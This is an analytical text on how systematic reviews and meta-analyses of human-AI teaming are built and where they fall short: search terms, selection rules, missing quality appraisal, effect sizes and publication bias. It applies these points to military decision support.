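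The early steps matter most, because reviewers don't read papers that the search misses. They can recover some of these by checking the reference lists of the papers they kept, but researchers tend to cite work that uses their own vocabulary. The choice of database matters too. *Humans and cyber-physical systems as teammates?*, a manufacturing review, found 102 records in Scopus and 956 in Google Scholar using the single keyword "human-machine-teaming".

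Many reviews follow PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses), a standard that lists what reviewers should report. One review's completed *PRISMA 2020 Checklist* shows where the manuscript covers each item, such as the inclusion and exclusion criteria. This reporting lets readers see how reviewers chose their studies and lets other researchers repeat the search. It doesn't show that the choices were good, because reviewers who searched one database for one phrase could still meet the standard by reporting that.

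### From 1,084 records to 104 studies

Several findings on changing autonomy come from a 2026 review by Kargarnovin and colleagues, which examined where researchers had tested human-AI teaming and which aspects they had studied. The team searched five databases for work published between January 2015 and August 2025.

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Returned by the databases | 1,084 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 957 |
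| Added from reference lists | 8 |
| Included in the review | 104 |

To be included, a paper had to be in English, be peer-reviewed, and report an experiment on human-AI teaming with human participants. The reviewers rejected opinion pieces, preprints, and proposals for untested frameworks. They excluded 861 of 965 records. The paper gives two figures for the studies added from reference lists, eight and five, which could both be right if three of the eight later failed the inclusion rules.

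Aviation, military and defence operations account for 12 percent of the included studies, compared with 19 percent for games. In the review's summary table, 12 studies are labelled as aviation or military, four of them as aviation only.

The team assigned each study one main aspect. Performance was the most common, with 24 studies, followed by trust with 15, while autonomy had only eight. In the summary table, only one of the autonomy studies is also in the aviation and defence group, and it used physiological signals to divide tasks between a pilot and an AI. A commander choosing between consent and veto for a targeting cell would therefore find very little direct evidence among the 104 studies.

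The count of eight understates how much of the research concerns autonomy. The table lists *Adapt and Overcome* under performance, although it asked people when an AI teammate's autonomy should change.

### What the review concludes

Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude that teams do better when people can predict what the AI will do, revise what they delegate to it, and match its autonomy to the phase of the task. Some of the supporting studies are directly relevant to military work. In a simulation of medical triage during a pandemic, teams felt more engaged and in control when the AI advised and people decided, or when people passed selected cases to the AI, than when the AI decided everything. In another study, people relied on an AI less as soon as its accuracy dropped, and their reliance only partly recovered after its accuracy did. Analysts whose software once mislabeled decoys might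 keep rejecting its correct labels after programmers had fixed the fault.

The review describes such findings in words without averaging them, so it can show that an effect has appeared somewhere, but not how large it usually is.

Kargarnovin and colleagues report a shift since 2020 from basic demonstrations in controlled settings to applied work with higher stakes. But their summary table has only five entries from before 2020, which is too few to show what earlier research was like. There was much earlier research on the subject, though many researchers used other names for it.

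### The missing quality appraisal

A scoping review maps a field, usually without grading the studies. Kargarnovin and colleagues say they chose a systematic review instead because their questions required them to evaluate study quality. Later in the same section, they say the studies were too varied for a single scoring tool, so they did not formally appraise them.

The team has a point about using a single appraisal tool, since laboratory experiments and field studies can go wrong in different ways. But reviewers can use a different checklist for each type of study. Without any appraisal, the review loses the advantage that the team gave as its reason for choosing this method.

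The reviews relied on peer review to keep out poor work, but it misses a lot. The 2009 experiment on adaptive help for supervising two vehicles was published even though its adaptive and fixed conditions were almost the same. Appraising the quality of studies also matters because readers tend to count papers. If five experiments with 20 students each found that explanations helped, and one with 2,000 analysts found that they did not, the count would be five to one in favour of explanations.

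### One subject under several names

Researchers have studied people working with capable machines under many names, including human-autonomy teaming, human-agent teaming, human-machine teaming and adaptive automation. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a review of definitions, treats human-autonomy teaming as a central concept in the field despite the different name. Kargarnovin and colleagues, however, searched for variations of "human-AI teaming" and "human-AI collaboration", and in some cases also required the word "teaming".

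The experiments in a 2022 review of human-autonomy teaming by O'Neill and colleagues are a good test of those search words. *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill's slides about the review, reports that it covered 76 empirical studies. The later search would find a study with "human-autonomy teaming" in its title only if a "human-AI" phrase also appeared in its abstract or keywords.

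Judging by its reference list, the later review seems to have missed many such studies. The list includes none of the experiments by Demir, Mercado, Walliser and their colleagues, published from 2016 onwards, that O'Neill's team cited. It also lacks the 2022 review itself and the four-drone comparison of consent and veto by Rebensky and colleagues, whose keywords include "human agent teaming". Some of these papers may have failed another selection rule, but they report experiments with people, so the search words are the most likely explanation. The review did include one paper with "Human-Autonomy teaming" in its title, although the subtitle also mentions "AI teammates".

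A search for "human-AI teaming" could also easily miss field research by armed forces. Schaefer, of the US Army Research Laboratory, describes live-fire exercises in Colorado in 2020, which provide rare evidence of what soldiers do with live weapons. The crews combined a manned vehicle and an armed unmanned one, and the laboratory called them "human-autonomy lethality teams". They often achieved qualifying gunnery scores, but reported only low to moderate trust and chose to do many tasks by hand.

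Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by searching for "human-agent", "human-autonomy" and "human-AI" together, with many synonyms.

### How a definition changes the findings

The 2022 review found that more autonomous agents tended to produce better results, but teams that included them tended to do worse than all-human teams. Training people and agents to work as a team consistently helped. Agents were no more useful on difficult tasks than on easy ones, which is discouraging for a headquarters that wants AI to help with its hardest problems.

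The definition of a team member limits how far the findings on autonomy apply to decision support. O'Neill and colleagues counted a machine as a team member only if it had some agency, which they took to begin at level 5 of the ten-level scale. Software that narrows the options or suggests one weapon works at levels 2 to 4, so the definition excludes it, even though it is among the most common forms of military decision support.

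O'Neill also notes that nearly all the research took place in laboratories, where student teams did simulated tasks with limited consequences. Of the 76 studies, 70 measured performance and 39 measured workload, but only 23 measured situation awareness. The review is therefore much more likely to detect the benefits of autonomy than the loss of awareness that worried Bainbridge.

### Thirty-five studies of adaptive automation

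Searching with different terms can also find evidence on a question that seemed neglected. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology* (not the Johnson of coactive design), searched for studies of adaptive automation from 2000 to 2025. The search returned 280 records, and 35 studies met the inclusion criteria. On average, adaptive automation, including some systems that let the operator make the change, improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.50. Help triggered by the operator's state was the most effective, while help triggered by poor performance was the least effective and least consistent.

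The pooled figures have two weaknesses. First, the comparison group could be either fixed automation or no automation, so an adaptive aid may do better than manual work simply because it provides help, not because it adapts. Second, the figures look approximate, because the margins of error for performance, safety and workload are all exactly ±0.25, although different sets of studies presumably measured each outcome.

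Johnson found no study that measured whether operators kept their skills over the long term, so this set of studies offers little direct support for the common argument that adaptive systems preserve skills.

### A review limited to military systems

Reviewers could avoid many of these problems by searching for military work directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) at Cranfield University in Britain did this in *Human Factor Analysis in Robotic and Autonomous Systems for Military Applications*. They searched only Scopus, using the terms "RAS" (robotic and autonomous systems), "military" and "human", with synonyms for each, and selected 38 studies.

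The 38 studies are more than three times as many as the 12 aviation and defence studies in the larger review, but the two reviews counted different things. Lee and colleagues accepted any study of such a system that explicitly involved a person, including proposals for new designs, whereas Kargarnovin and colleagues required an experiment. Lee's team also classed only 13 of the 38 as having a military application and 17 as information and intelligence.

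Most of the selected studies that dealt with a particular kind of vehicle were about drones. The review found no papers on people working with uncrewed ships or submarines, although navies were already using them. Of the 24 studies for which the review recorded a level of autonomy, 19 involved operator assistance or partial autonomy, and only 2 involved full autonomy.

The review covers designs well but is a poor guide to results. It links levels of autonomy to needs such as trust and understanding mainly by argument, and doesn't combine measurements from experiments. Lee and colleagues also excluded ethics research and any study they could not access. The access rule is especially limiting for a military subject because armed forces restrict access to many of their own trials. The paper follows PRISMA, but its text doesn't give the number of records the search returned, so readers can't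 tell how selective the team was.

### Different studies under the same name

A shared label can also group studies that have little in common. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*. They sorted 419 papers by title and abstract, then chose 86 on human-AI teaming and related work to read in full.

Research on human-AI teaming can include both a study of one doctor reviewing bowel videos with AI help and a study of an intensive care team coordinating with an AI agent. Only the intensive care study provides evidence about how several people work together. Averaging their results would mix the accuracy of one person's decisions with the performance of a team.

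Based on their titles and abstracts, 74 of the 86 papers seemed to be core studies, with direct evidence about a specific arrangement of people and AI, and the other 12 seemed borderline. After full reading, 36 of the 74 no longer counted as core studies, but four of the 12 did. Words such as "team" were a poor guide, since 14 of 27 studies of one person with one AI used them.

Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. In a targeting cell, if the analyst sees the software's confidence score but the commander sees only the label, the commander's trust may depend on the analyst as much as on the software. Without knowing who saw what, readers can't tell whether the researchers measured trust in the software alone or also trust in the analyst.

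Shi and colleagues also had language models screen the papers. All four separate runs agreed on 53 screening decisions, but 32 percent of those decisions differed from the labels that people gave after reading the full papers. Runs of similar models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

Shi and colleagues chose papers from areas where mistaken comparisons seemed likely to matter, so these percentages don't describe the whole field. The human labels are not perfect either, since only one person did the main coding for 62 of the 86 papers. The audit is still a good reason to distrust any total based on abstracts alone, especially when the rules depend on details that abstracts leave out.

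### Putting different results on one scale

A meta-analysis combines results numerically. One experiment may measure the share of vehicles that people identify correctly, while another measures minutes per plan, so researchers first need a common scale. Many use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores within them:

g = J·(M₁ − M₂) / S

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and S is their pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the difference.

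Suppose 20 analysts with AI identify an average of 75 vehicles out of 100, and another 20 without AI identify 70. If the standard deviation is 10, the difference is half a standard deviation. For groups of this size, the small-sample correction J is about 0.98, so Hedges' g is about 0.49. If the analysts' scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 5, the same five-vehicle gain would give a g of about 0.98.

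A large g therefore doesn't always mean a large practical benefit. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Missing five fewer launchers could produce the same g as wrongly labelling five fewer farm trucks.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The journal version, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gives a search string with four groups of words, for people, AI, collaboration and experiments. A paper needed one word from each group, such as "participants", "machine learning", "assist" and a word for an experiment. A search like this can find an experiment on AI advice that was never described as teaming.

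Because the search was so broad, the team had to go through 5,126 papers to find the 74 that qualified, or about one in 70. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

On average, the studies showed augmentation, meaning that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but not synergy, because the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

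Results depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either one alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
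| Classifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than guessing, so they had no sound basis for overruling the AI. This would be a problem for targeting, since armed forces are most likely to buy software for jobs it does better than people.

The type of task also mattered. When teams chose from a fixed set of options, they did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better (g = 0.19), though this gain could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Labelling a vehicle and approving a course of action are choices between options, while drafting a course of action is more like creation.

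These experiments are old, and most used AI that classified or predicted, so they are a poor guide to current language models but still relevant to image-recognition software.

### The October 2026 update

The same researchers later used AI agents to search for papers, screen them, read them and extract the numbers in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The new analysis covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and draws on almost entirely different studies from their earlier one.

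The agents began with 1,759 records from two databases and 12 earlier reviews. For each paper they included, they then added the papers it cited and the papers that cited it, which brought the total to 15,495 records. Screening reduced these to 2,403 papers, and full reading reduced them to 420, which contained 1,955 effect sizes.

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
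| People with AI against the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. The estimate is fairly precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.61.

The figure of −0.35 rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 effects, from 54 experiments, include a score for the AI alone. The confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, and leaving out eight unusual experiments changes the figure to −0.20. Researchers who test the AI alone may also choose different tasks from those who don't. The two figures therefore shouldn't be added to conclude that AI beats people by 0.88 standard deviations.

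Part of the shortfall may come from comparing the human-AI team with whichever of the two scored higher alone. Suppose people and AI both have a true score of 80 on a task, and an experiment measures each with a standard error of two points. The higher of the two measured scores will average about 81, so a team whose true score is also 80 would seem about a point worse by chance. This effect matters most when people and AI are closely matched, and it can't explain much of the gap where the AI is far ahead.

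Better AI has not, on average, produced synergy in the published experiments, but pairing people with AI may still have been useful. Where the law requires a person to decide, the 0.53 figure is more relevant.

### What made collaboration work better

As one would expect, AI in the new data helped people most when it was better at the task than they were.

People and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task, whether they were compared with people alone or with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. By 2024 only three experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to show an effect. The finding applies more closely to the Swedish screening trial, where software decided how many radiologists read each scan, than to a cell where an analyst re-judges every label.

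Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, although they had made no significant difference in the 2024 review. Generative AI may write better explanations, or the experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways.

Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They tested each feature separately, although features tend to occur together. They also did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the patterns could be due to chance. To show that dividing the work causes better results, researchers would have to randomly assign teams to divide it or not.

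### Why the average is a poor forecast

Results differ between studies partly by chance, because each study has a limited number of participants. The I² statistic estimates the share of the variation that this chance does not explain. In the 2026 update, I² is about 93 percent for the comparison with people alone and 94 percent for the comparison with the better party.

The experiments therefore measured many different effects, not one underlying effect with random error, and the average describes none of them in particular. A force that bought a planning assistant because of the average of 0.53 might get a much larger benefit, or none. It would learn more from a small trial with its own staff and software than from a more precise average.

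Small experiments also reported larger gains over people alone. This can happen when journals or researchers publish small studies only if the results are impressive. A statistical method estimated that no studies were missing, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that some still could be.

The automation adds its own risks. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent from a different family of AI models checked another 30. The second agent agreed with 90 percent of screening decisions and found no errors in the extracted statistics. Finding no errors in a sample of 30 is still compatible with errors in up to about a tenth of all the papers.

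Wrongly rejected papers are the greater concern because the screening agent discarded 13,092 records. If 1 percent of those were eligible, the analysis would be missing about 131 papers, almost a third as many as it includes. Shi and colleagues' audit is also a reason for caution here, although it is easier to judge whether a paper reports scores for people with and without AI than what kind of team it studied.

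### Gaps in the research

Reviewers find some gaps by searching for a kind of study and finding very little. For decision support, the most important of these gaps is the lack of tests with people. Salmela, Okkonen and Heikkiniemi (2025), in *State-of-the-Art in Human-Centric Studies of AI-Enhanced Situational Awareness*, looked for research on AI that helps soldiers, police and other security staff understand a situation. Their search returned 724 articles, of which 135 seemed relevant. They discarded 95 of those because the researchers had measured only how well the AI model worked, without testing what it did for its users.

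Salmela and colleagues included 39 articles and analysed them mainly by counting words. For example, "autonomous" appeared nearly five times as often in 2021–2024 as in 2017–2020. Such counts show what researchers write about, but not whether situation awareness improved.

Another gap, O'Neill points out, is that researchers almost never study how trust, workload and coordination change as a team works together. A targeting cell may use the same software for months, which is long enough for analysts to learn how it behaves, lose skills or stop checking its output.

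### Gaps that the rules create

Other evidence exists, but the selection rules exclude it. Some of the most informative studies and records on military decision support would not qualify for either of the two largest recent reviews:

| Evidence | Kargarnovin and colleagues | The 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns | Not experiments | Not experiments |
| The DASH exercises | No peer-reviewed results | No peer-reviewed results |
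| The four-drone experiment | Search words probably don't match | Scripted drones, not generative AI |
| The Swedish screening trial | Search words probably don't match | Software is not generative AI |

Each selection rule is sensible. Press releases about DASH, for example, lack the sample sizes and scoring rules that a meta-analysis needs. But together, the selection rules favour short experiments with volunteers, because those are the easiest to publish in the required form.

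Most of these reviews also accepted only papers in English, which leaves out work that Chinese, Russian or Israeli researchers publish in their own languages. Citation searches can miss studies too. None of the 12 reviews that helped to start the 2026 update was about defence, and its agents could find military experiments by following citations only if those experiments were connected to papers they had already included.

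The evidence missing because of secrecy is the hardest gap to assess. Public reviews lack tests of targeting software on real imagery with trained analysts. Armed forces run such tests but classify many of the results. This could bias the public record in either direction, because a force may hide a failure that an enemy could exploit or hide a success to keep an advantage. Companies and programme offices, however, have a reason to publicise success.

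Releasing favorable results more often than unfavorable ones can greatly inflate the average effect in a review. Suppose a military force runs ten trials of a planning tool. Five show a gain of 0.5 standard deviations and five show a loss of 0.3, for an average gain of 0.1. If the force releases four of the successes and one of the failures, the public average is 0.34. A reviewer who found every released trial would still overstate the benefit more than threefold.

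A defence ministry could reduce this problem without revealing how any system works. It could register all trials before they start and have researchers with security clearance review all the results by the same rules. It could then publish the number of trials, how many the reviewers excluded and why, and the pooled effects for people alone, AI alone and people with AI.
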